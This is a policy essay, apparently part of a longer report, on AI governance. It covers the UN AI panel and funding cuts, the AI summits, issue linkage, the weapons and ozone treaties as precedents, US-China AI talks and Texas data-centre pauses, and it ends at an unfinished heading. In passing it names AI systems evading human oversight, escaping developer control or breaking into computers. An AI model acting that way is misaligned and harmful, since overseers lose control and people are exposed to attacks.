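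UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres began in 2025, has reduced the UN's staff. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the 2026 regular budget was $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before. By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres proposed cutting another 1.2% in 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*. His proposed 2026 budget spared programmes for small island states and the poorest countries and took most from administration and support, according to Voice of Vienna's *UN Chief Slashes 2026 Budget, Warns Organization Faces 'Race to Bankruptcy'*. That would protect small states' projects but reduce the support that every international meeting depends on.

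The UN is short of money because governments paid late or refused to pay. AI did not cause the shortfall, which is far larger than anything the UN spends on AI. The AI panel still published its report on schedule, but the shortage ruled out the ordinary way of paying for a new body, so the panel relies on a few donors. If Germany or Japan stops contributing, the General Assembly has no spare money to replace the lost funds.

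This reliance also raises doubts about whose interests the panel serves. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, but that the report leaves open how the panel secures it. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN doesn't review their findings. But the EU pointed out in June that many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel manages those ties in practice.

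### Did the climate panel make the AI panel easier to create?

People who wanted a scientific body for AI had an obvious model in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence" modeled on it. The American government objected, and the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller forum for like-minded countries. The UN's advisory body returned to the IPCC model in 2024, and the following year the General Assembly asked its AI panel to write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost how the IPCC has long described its own work.

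The Assembly copied the purpose of the climate panel more closely than its structure.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, which choose scientists to write the reports | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts themselves |
| Pace | A full assessment every five to seven years | One report a year, plus briefs |
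| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | Voluntary contributions from governments and a foundation |

Most of the changes make the AI panel faster. A summary that almost 200 governments approve line by line is hard to disown, but it takes years to prepare, and AI would have changed by the time the summary appeared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) wanted an even faster schedule, with each working group reporting every six months. The AI panel's speed comes with weaker backing from governments, since none of them has to accept its findings.

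This is the kind of spillover Kingdon described. Climate diplomats had already shown that rival governments could share a scientific assessment, and supporters of an AI panel could explain what they wanted in a few words. The precedent saved them time on design. It did much less to create political will, since the resolution came seven years after the French and Canadian proposal, after AI itself had changed.

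The precedent didn't win over the United States either. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). A month earlier, President Trump had announced that the country would leave the IPCC and the climate convention. His government opposed international bodies for both AI and climate change rather than choosing between them, and its unpaid dues weaken the UN's work on both.

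### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The best-known international meetings on AI began outside the UN. In November 2023 the British government invited the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the later summits. The summits' declarations are not binding, but they record what governments were willing to prioritize.

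| Summit | Endorsed by | Catastrophic risk | Environment, development and investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Central, with a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Climate and development appear as uses for AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Prominent, as "severe risks" | Innovation and inclusion join safety as main aims; energy use appears |
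| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | Absent | Sustainability is in the title; large investments announced |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies | Absent | Development and access to AI lead; energy efficiency has a smaller place |

Of the AI summits, Bletchley focused most narrowly on danger. Its declaration named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern and covered the risk of people losing control of AI. The countries present also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts led by Bengio published in January 2025. So Bengio now leads two international assessments of AI, and both have to cover much of the same evidence on extreme risks.

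The agenda began to widen in Seoul without reducing attention to safety. Ministers there encouraged developers to consider AI's use of energy and other resources. In the same statement, they described severe risks in more detail than at Bletchley, including systems that could evade human oversight or help people build chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen AI companies also promised to publish plans for managing such risks, and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

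The summits changed direction in Paris, where France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and treated safety as one part of a theme called "trust". The final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". It mentioned the promises from Bletchley and Seoul but contained no warning of catastrophe. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Britain and the United States did not sign the statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

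India called its event the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. Both the United States and Britain signed the summit's declaration this time. Safety returned as one of seven themes, but mainly as a way to make people trust AI enough to adopt it. Indian ministers said companies had pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure.

### Climate change or economic rivalry?

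The Seoul and New Delhi summits suggest that sustainability didn't crowd out catastrophic risk in Paris, although it entered the title just as catastrophic risk disappeared. In Seoul, ministers covered both AI's energy use and severe risks in one statement. A declaration has no fixed length, unlike a 22-minute news bulletin, so its drafters can add a paragraph on energy without deleting one on biological weapons. In New Delhi, the environment had a smaller place than in Paris, but catastrophic risk didn't regain any ground, as it should have if the environment had been displacing it.

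Investment fits the record better, since it gained importance at both summits where catastrophic risk was missing. In the weeks before Paris, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned European governments against regulating too much. His government was also hostile to climate policy, so it can hardly have dropped safety to focus on climate change.

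Earlier French policy is further evidence of this. In late 2023, France tried to soften the EU's AI Act, partly to protect the French AI company Mistral. It was planning an event about opportunity and investment well before DeepSeek's release or President Trump's return to office. A host country that wants to promote its own AI industry has a reason to play down AI's dangers, regardless of its views on climate change.

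Still, climate concerns may have had a small effect. A summit lasts only a few days, and sessions on energy leave ministers less time for other subjects. Sustainability also gave the French hosts an attractive public purpose for an event that was largely about investment, which may have made the missing warnings less noticeable. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare drafts of the Paris statement and find out who removed what, but governments rarely publish such drafts.

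Downs would offer another explanation, that alarm was unusually high in 2023 and would have faded whoever the host was. Some of the work on catastrophic risk also moved elsewhere. In November 2024 the government institutes that test AI formed a network where specialists could discuss dangerous capabilities without heads of government. A declaration with less about safety is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. However, the network can't give its members legal powers over companies.

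### What a broader agenda gained

Defenders of the later summits can point out that the number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. A meeting about how American and Chinese companies test their most powerful models offers little to a country without such companies. Subjects such as training, access to computers and protection from floods give its government a reason to attend.

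That growth is partly because Britain had deliberately kept its guest list short. More signatures also don't mean stronger commitments. The United States didn't sign the Paris text. It signed the one in New Delhi, but its representative there rejected the idea of global governance of AI. The promise most relevant to catastrophic risk came from 16 companies in Seoul, and the presence of another 60 governments would have added little to its value.

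The UN provides the best evidence that international bodies can take on AI while dealing with other hazards. The Group of 77, which represents 134 developing countries, supported a scientific panel on AI while pressing for technology transfer and help with building expertise. The General Assembly promised work on those subjects in the resolution that created the panel, which it adopted without a vote. The panel has members from 37 countries, and one of its working groups covers both security and the environment. This breadth evidently didn't force the panel to leave out the warning of catastrophe, which appears in its report but which ministers omitted at the Paris and New Delhi summits. The panel's members are scientists serving in a personal capacity and, unlike the summits' hosts, had no investments to announce.

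Breadth could matter again during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Most voting governments have no leading AI company, and many will judge the two bodies by whether the help with training and technology has arrived.

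## Is it better to negotiate over hazards together or separately?

Governments could negotiate over climate change and AI together, making agreement on one depend on agreement on the other. This approach, called issue linkage, can produce deals that separate talks would not, but it can also let a dispute over one subject prevent agreement on the other.

### How a package succeeds or fails

Suppose State A has a long, low-lying coast and many AI companies. State B burns a lot of coal and worries about AI systems it doesn't control. A climate deal would help A and burden B somewhat, while an AI deal would do the reverse.

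| Agreement | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Climate deal alone | +3 | −1 |
| AI deal alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both deals | +2 | +2 |
| Both deals and B's trade demand | −1 | +4 |

B turns down the climate deal and A turns down the AI deal, even though each deal would produce more gain than loss overall. If the two governments agree to sign either both deals or neither, signing both gains each government two points.

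B's exporters then ask for better access to A's market, which would give B two points but take three from A. The package now leaves A one point worse off than no agreement, so A rejects it, and B loses the two points it could have had. B would do better to drop the demand, but its leaders may refuse if they think A is bluffing or have already promised the exporters a result. If the demand had taken only one point from A, A would still have gained from the package and might have accepted it.

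A could also have bought the climate deal. If it had paid B the equivalent of two points, both would have gained one. But voters tend to dislike sending money to a rival power, and a package replaces the payment with a concession. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) described linkage as an exchange from which both sides gain. It noted that most well-known proposals for linkage had a less friendly purpose, which was to use a government's power in one field to win concessions in another. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War.

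Package deals become harder to put together as more countries join. Two states negotiating over two issues have four gains and losses to weigh, while 190 states have 380, and in talks that require consensus, a single country that would lose can block the deal. Tollison and Willett themselves thought that linking issues would be burdensome with many parties, according to a literature review by Vaaßen.

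Later models do not give a general answer either. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, asked when governments would vote to link two negotiations before starting them. Linkage can lead more countries to help with a problem that each would rather leave to others, as many do with climate change, but it may reduce the number that cooperate on the second subject. A country willing to share the results of AI safety tests might refuse if it also had to close coal plants. The economists Paola Conconi and Carlo Perroni, in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), also found that the effect of linkage depends on the case.

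Trade talks offer some evidence that packages can work. When the United States negotiated with Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999, both opened their farm markets more readily if the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. Manufacturers who wanted to export then had a reason to press their own governments for concessions on farming. A package covering climate and AI might gain similar support, but only if AI companies wanted something from it badly enough to lobby for the climate half.

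### Why Britain separated germs from gas

For decades governments treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. The same military units often worked on both, and toxins, the poisons that living things make, fall somewhere between them. After gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of both poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". But it didn't ban making or storing the weapons, and many countries reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first.

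In July 1968 Fred Mulley, Britain's minister for disarmament, told Parliament that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, according to Hansard (1968), the record of British parliamentary debates. Five weeks later Britain gave the committee a working paper proposing a separate treaty on biological weapons (*Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, 2018). In July 1969 Mulley presented a full draft. It would have banned producing and possessing biological weapons as well as using them (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

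Britain thought that a ban on biological weapons alone would be quicker to negotiate than one that also covered chemical weapons. Armies had used gas on a huge scale, and both superpowers kept large stocks of it to deter each other. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and denied that the 1925 Protocol covered them. Far fewer generals wanted biological weapons, which act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the side that uses them.

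The British draft treaty did not provide for inspections. Hugh Jenkins, a member of Parliament, asked the government to accept inspection of all chemical and biological weapons sites. George Thomson replied for the government that inspecting biological sites would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states", according to Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*.

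The Soviet Union and its allies objected to the separation, as did several countries outside both blocs, including Sweden. They feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would imply that chemical weapons were more acceptable, and that governments would lose interest in banning chemical weapons after one success. Some British supporters also had doubts. Hansard records that Lord Brockway, a veteran peace campaigner, congratulated the government on its draft and then asked whether it was still necessary to separate the two. In September 1969 the Soviet bloc proposed a single treaty covering both.

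The deadlock ended in two steps. That November President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally and backed the British approach, while keeping American chemical weapons as a deterrent. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty, and in August the two superpowers presented identical drafts.

Britain then refused to sponsor the treaty it had first proposed, as press headlines in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show. The superpowers had left out Britain's explicit ban on use and its plan for the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspected attacks. The treaty still opened for signature in April 1972, and a chemical weapons treaty followed almost 21 years later.

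| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Entered into force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes, of weapons sites and relevant industry |
| If a member suspects cheating | It can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto | It can ask for an inspection at short notice |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of three or four people, created in 2006 | About 500 |

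### What separation gained and cost

Negotiating over biological and chemical weapons separately allowed governments to ban biological weapons two decades before they could agree to ban chemical ones. The immediate effect on stockpiles was smaller than it might seem, because Britain had given up its offensive biological programme in the 1950s and Nixon had ordered the destruction of the American stocks before the treaty existed. But the treaty made those decisions much harder for later governments to reverse, and it bound countries that had never made such a decision.

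The treaty did not bind the Soviet Union in practice. After signing it, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 residents. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and without inspectors other governments could not prove them wrong. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

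A joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons would probably not have included inspections in 1972 either, because the Soviet government was then refusing to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. Its own joint draft relied on each country to police itself. Separating the treaties became a disadvantage by 1987, when Soviet leaders had changed their minds about inspections. Diplomats were still working on the chemical treaty, but they had signed the biological one 15 years before. If both treaties had still been under negotiation, the diplomats might have extended some of the chemical inspections to biology.

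Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and failed. Experts studied the question from 1992 to 1994, and a negotiating group then worked on it until 2001, according to CBW Events. The group's draft borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, with compulsory declarations, site visits and investigations of serious suspicions. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and military laboratories. Another working group took up the problem in 2023.

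Biological weapons would have been hard to inspect for under any treaty, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and laboratory staff can destroy the evidence in a day. Chemical weapons are easier to verify, since a useful arsenal takes tonnes of material, and inspectors can count shells and watch incinerators. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical stocks that treaty members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. If negotiators had insisted on solving both problems together, they might have had no treaty on either by 1993.

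The objectors' other fear, that gas would be forgotten, was partly justified. The 1972 treaty required its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and they did so for 21 years. During that time, Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. The superpowers' dispute over inspections probably explains more of the delay than the decision to separate chemical from biological weapons. It's also unclear whether a chemical treaty would have stopped Iraq, which had already promised in the 1925 Protocol not to use such weapons.

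### How the ozone treaty came to cover greenhouse gases

Governments acted on ozone depletion first and later used the same treaty against climate change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, and its members later agreed to phase them out.

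CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the most common kinds warms the planet as much as several thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty therefore also slowed climate change, although its members signed it to protect the ozone layer.

Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, estimated how much the treaty helped the climate. They compared emissions under the treaty with a scenario without it, in which emissions kept growing by 2% to 3% a year. They calculated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing the equivalent of about 10 to 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This was five or six times the yearly reduction that the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, was meant to achieve between 2008 and 2012. Environmental Protection's *NOAA Report Finds Efforts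 to Protect Earth's Ozone Layer* (2007) expresses the benefit as equivalent to seven to 12 years of rising carbon dioxide concentrations.

Nobody can check how fast CFC use would have grown without the Montreal Protocol. Many consumers had stopped buying CFC sprays after the 1974 warning, and the United States had banned most of them in 1978. But even if emissions would otherwise have stayed at their 1987 level, this treaty to protect the ozone layer had done more for the climate by 2010 than Kyoto, the first climate treaty with binding targets, was designed to do.

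They had also created a new problem. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases, mainly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so don't harm the ozone layer. The most common HFC in car air conditioners warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. As incomes rose in hot countries, people bought more air conditioners, and HFC emissions grew. In 2009 Velders and other researchers projected that by 2050 these emissions could equal 9% to 19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions if nobody controlled them.

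That year small island states and then the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. In a later paper, Velders, Molina and others argued that countries could act quickly because replacements with little effect on the climate were already available, according to *Reducing Production of Super Greenhouse Gas Under Montreal Protocol* (2012) by IGSD, an American environmental group.

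India, China and several Gulf states objected that HFCs do not harm ozone and that the Kyoto Protocol already covered them. The choice of treaty also affected who would pay, because Kyoto set binding limits only for rich countries, while the ozone treaty required developing countries to act too, though later and with financial help.

Overcoming these objections took seven years. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the Protocol's 197 parties agreed to cut HFC production and use by more than 80% by the late 2040s. Rich countries began in 2019. China and most developing countries had to stop increasing their HFC use in 2024, and India and some of the hottest countries have until 2028.

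A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. That is a large amount for one family of gases, HFCs, given the Paris Agreement's goal of holding total warming to 1.5 °C or well below 2 °C. But the estimate assumes that HFCs would otherwise be unregulated, and the European Union and others had their own rules before Kigali, so not all of the difference is due to the treaty.

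### Why joining them worked

Governments moved a climate problem into a treaty that already had the means to deal with it. Unlike A and B in the invented example, they did not trade ozone concessions for climate concessions.

The same industry caused both problems. The companies that made CFCs also made HFCs and their replacements, so a rule against one product created a market for the next. DuPont, once the world's largest CFC producer, had fought early regulation, but by 2007 one of its scientists was among Velders's co-authors. Regulators already knew the factories and the trade associations. Most climate policy threatens oil companies far more, because few could replace their main product so easily.

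The Multilateral Fund, which rich countries had financed since 1991, paid developing countries for the extra cost of giving up harmful gases. It had spent more than $3 billion before Kigali and also paid the salaries of ozone officials in over 140 countries. This was a great advantage for small governments that couldn't staff another set of negotiations, because their ozone officers could take on HFCs without a new ministry, a new secretariat or much more travel.

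The Protocol also restricts trade in controlled gases with countries that stay outside it. A country that made refrigerators but refused to join would have lost its suppliers and some of its customers. Every country had joined by 2009, and the amendment applies a similar trade ban to HFCs from 2033.

Finally, the members could measure what they were controlling, because a small number of factories made the gases and governments reported production, imports and exports in tonnes. Some cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists found an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and traced much of it to eastern China, but the emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

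### When Taiwan stopped the climate talks

Negotiating over a hazard separately can't protect those talks from other disputes if one side decides to link them. From 2021 the Biden administration tried to keep climate change apart from its disputes with China. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, rejected this and compared climate cooperation to an oasis that the surrounding desert would swallow.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending talks on climate change, drugs and migration, and cancelling several military meetings. These subjects were unrelated to the visit. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, complained that this punished the whole world rather than the United States.

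The climate talks resumed after President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Bali that November, so the suspension lasted only about three months. A joint working group that the two countries had promised in 2021 didn't start work until late 2023, although the suspension was probably not the only reason. Most climate policy is national, so the break did little visible damage. Congress passed its largest climate law the same month the talks stopped, and Chinese companies kept building solar farms at record speed. A break of the same length could matter more for AI if it came while a dangerous system was spreading from one country to the other.

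The first American and Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, but they led to no joint statement and no second meeting under Biden. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet in November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this despite the suspension partly because neither side had to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or explain how its launch systems worked. Little further cooperation followed before 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

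### AI on the trade negotiators' agenda

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, which their governments then assigned to their trade negotiators. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange that September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

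When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the AI dialogue was one of many announcements. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) also lists a longer tariff truce, a plan to reduce tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Chinese purchases of American coal. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue".

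A package that includes AI does not necessarily help with other hazards. This one included purchases of coal, the most polluting of the main fuels. If the coal sale helped persuade Xi or Trump to agree to the AI dialogue, then combining the subjects did slight harm to the climate. But nothing published shows that the AI part depended on the coal or the tariffs, and they may have appeared in the same announcement simply because the same people negotiated them.

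The arrangement has a practical advantage. Bessent and He meet often, speak for their presidents and have a reason to keep talking, since both countries want to avoid another trade war. Technical officials in a separate AI dialogue might have waited months to meet. But trade officials aren't experts on AI, and they could give ground on it in exchange for concessions on other issues.

Computer chips are the obvious candidate. China wants the advanced American chips that companies use to train AI systems, and the United States restricts their sale to preserve its lead. If China offered safety measures only in return for chips, the American government would probably conclude, as A did about market access, that agreeing would hurt it more than the rest of the package would help. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate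 meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks.

An early test of this came on 16 November, when the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese account of the meeting includes a call for more coordination on AI safety and doesn't mention the chip restrictions. Unlike the Taiwan dispute, which had stopped the climate talks, the chip dispute did not immediately stop the AI talks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because both presidents wanted to protect the tariff truce and China considers Taiwan far more important than chips.

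The results so far are modest. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, which would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, says the two sides had set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and prepared for it through their trade consultations. By early December, neither government seemed to have published an account of that round.

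The incident channel also remained undefined. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country as one possible trigger. He thought the channel could stay useful at times of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

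Past experience with crisis lines is less reassuring. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, part of one of the forums China cancelled in 2022, met in Shanghai in November 2026. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the AI dialogue continues, that will be much better evidence that trade negotiators can handle AI.

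### Which parts of AI resemble which case?

Among military uses of AI, nuclear launch decisions are most like biological weapons in 1969. Few commanders want a machine to make them, so governments can agree to keep AI out of them without settling the rest. Other military uses are more like chemical weapons were then, because armed forces already rely on AI to choose targets and guide drones and expect their rivals to do the same. A government that insisted on one treaty for all of them might wait 20 years. But an agreement on launch decisions alone would be as hard to verify as the biological treaty, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software. It could also let leaders claim success and move on. To reduce that danger, they could set a date for starting talks on inspections when they sign the agreement, instead of making an open-ended promise to keep negotiating,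 as negotiators did in 1972.

Some parts of AI would be much easier to inspect than others. Training one of the most advanced models takes a vast number of chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and these are at least as hard to hide as a chemical weapons plant. A finished model is more like a germ culture, because someone can copy it onto a few drives and the copy works as well as the original. An agreement that began checks only after training would repeat the weakness of the biological treaty.

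The ozone treaty is a more useful precedent for dangers that come from the same AI models. A handful of companies make the most advanced models, and the same model might help with a cyberattack, help design a pathogen and escape its developers' control. Governments that had agreed to test models for one of these dangers could add another later without building a second institution, as the treaty's members did when they added HFCs to its list of controlled gases.

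Most of the other conditions for the ozone treaty's success are missing for AI. AI companies, unlike the chemical companies, have no replacement product that would let them profit from a ban. No fund pays poorer countries to take part. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to tonnes of gas as a quantity a treaty could measure, but it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of chips. Trade measures look more promising, as very few companies can make the best chips. Under the Montreal Protocol, any country could secure its supplies by joining, so an AI treaty on that model would have to offer China chips in return for keeping the rules. That would conflict with the current policy of the United States, which restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead of it.

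Governments already have a treaty they could use against biological weapons designed with AI. The 1972 convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful purpose "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies equally to pathogens that an AI system helped to design. Adding AI to the convention's work would therefore require inspectors and money, but no new ban. The ozone treaty already had a fund that could pay for work on HFCs, whereas the biological treaty has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff, even for its original task.

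AI and climate change have much less in common than ozone and climate change did. Apart from the electricity that data centres use, they involve different industries, officials and measurements, so a treaty on one could not easily cover the other. A joint agreement would have to be an exchange like the one between A and B, and either side could block it with a demand about trade or Taiwan.

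## Do environmental disputes over data centres help or hinder AI regulation?

AI policy and climate policy overlap most directly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data, run websites, or train and operate AI models. In 2026, many Americans who had never thought much about AI argued about data centres at local meetings, and the governors of Texas and New York stopped approvals for new ones. These disputes help AI governance if they lead to rules on AI systems, but they may lead only to rules on the data centres themselves.

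### How data centres became a political issue

Most objections to data centres are unrelated to what the computers inside are doing. When a utility builds power lines and generators for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers, so households can end up paying for equipment they don't need. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) cites a projection that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030. Their share was about 4.4% in 2023.

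Many data centres also need water for cooling. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told the two reporters that this use was "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", because one large site can strain a small town's supply. About 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, but developers plan most of the new ones for rural areas, where they take up open land and bring noise, lights and traffic. Some data centres burn gas on site, which pollutes the air and adds to carbon emissions.

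Electricity bills had become an election issue by November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's main power company after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Opinion across the country then changed quickly. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) gives the results of two Pew Research Center surveys, the second of them with 10,548 adults:

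| Americans who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

The share of rural residents who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%. Among Republicans, the share who said data centres harmed nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24% in January to 42% by the summer.

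### What the AP poll found

The Associated Press, the research organisation NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago interviewed 3,424 adults in July 2026. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%. Almost half of all adults expected AI to do the environment more harm than good, compared with a third in 2025.

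| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | About two thirds | About four in ten |
| Would require data centres to use clean energy | About eight in ten | 56% |
| Would limit the number of new data centres | Most | Most |

Democrats and Republicans have moved further apart in how concerned they are about AI's environmental impacts. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, which describes the 2025 poll, reported a 13-point gap, the smallest for any industry the poll covered. A year later the gap was about 25 points. But most people in both parties wanted limits on new data centres, probably because Republicans who aren't worried about emissions may still be worried about their electricity bills. If people come to see data centres mainly as a climate issue, some Republicans could stop supporting limits.

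Concern about AI's environmental impact is also out of proportion to the impact itself. Livestock farming causes more than 10% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and all data centres together cause less than 1%, yet only about three in ten Americans were highly concerned about the environmental impact of meat production or air travel. One reason may be that people notice a new data centre more readily than farms that have been there for decades.

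### What Texas paused

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered state regulators to audit the data centres seeking to connect to the main Texas grid, and to approve no more connections for them until the audit was finished. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* notes that he had called Texas the centre of American AI less than a year before. Developers had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres, compared with the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts.

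The order covered data centres of every size and type, including those for cloud storage and cryptocurrency, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). It probably did not apply in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to start drawing power.

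In September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found the state was still approving some construction permits in October, and that the environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. On 3 November Abbott unexpectedly lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres affect communities, and the agency started issuing permits again. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

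By late November, only the permit pause was publicly known to have ended. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Most projects can't run without a connection, even if they have a permit. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss its findings a week later.

The pause also delayed much less than 474 gigawatts of real construction. In September ERCOT put only 66 gigawatts of projects in its top category and excluded 302 gigawatts from the first group study. Developers can request power at several sites and build on one, and the head of the utility commission had said in June that much of the requested demand would never come to Texas.

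### What New York paused

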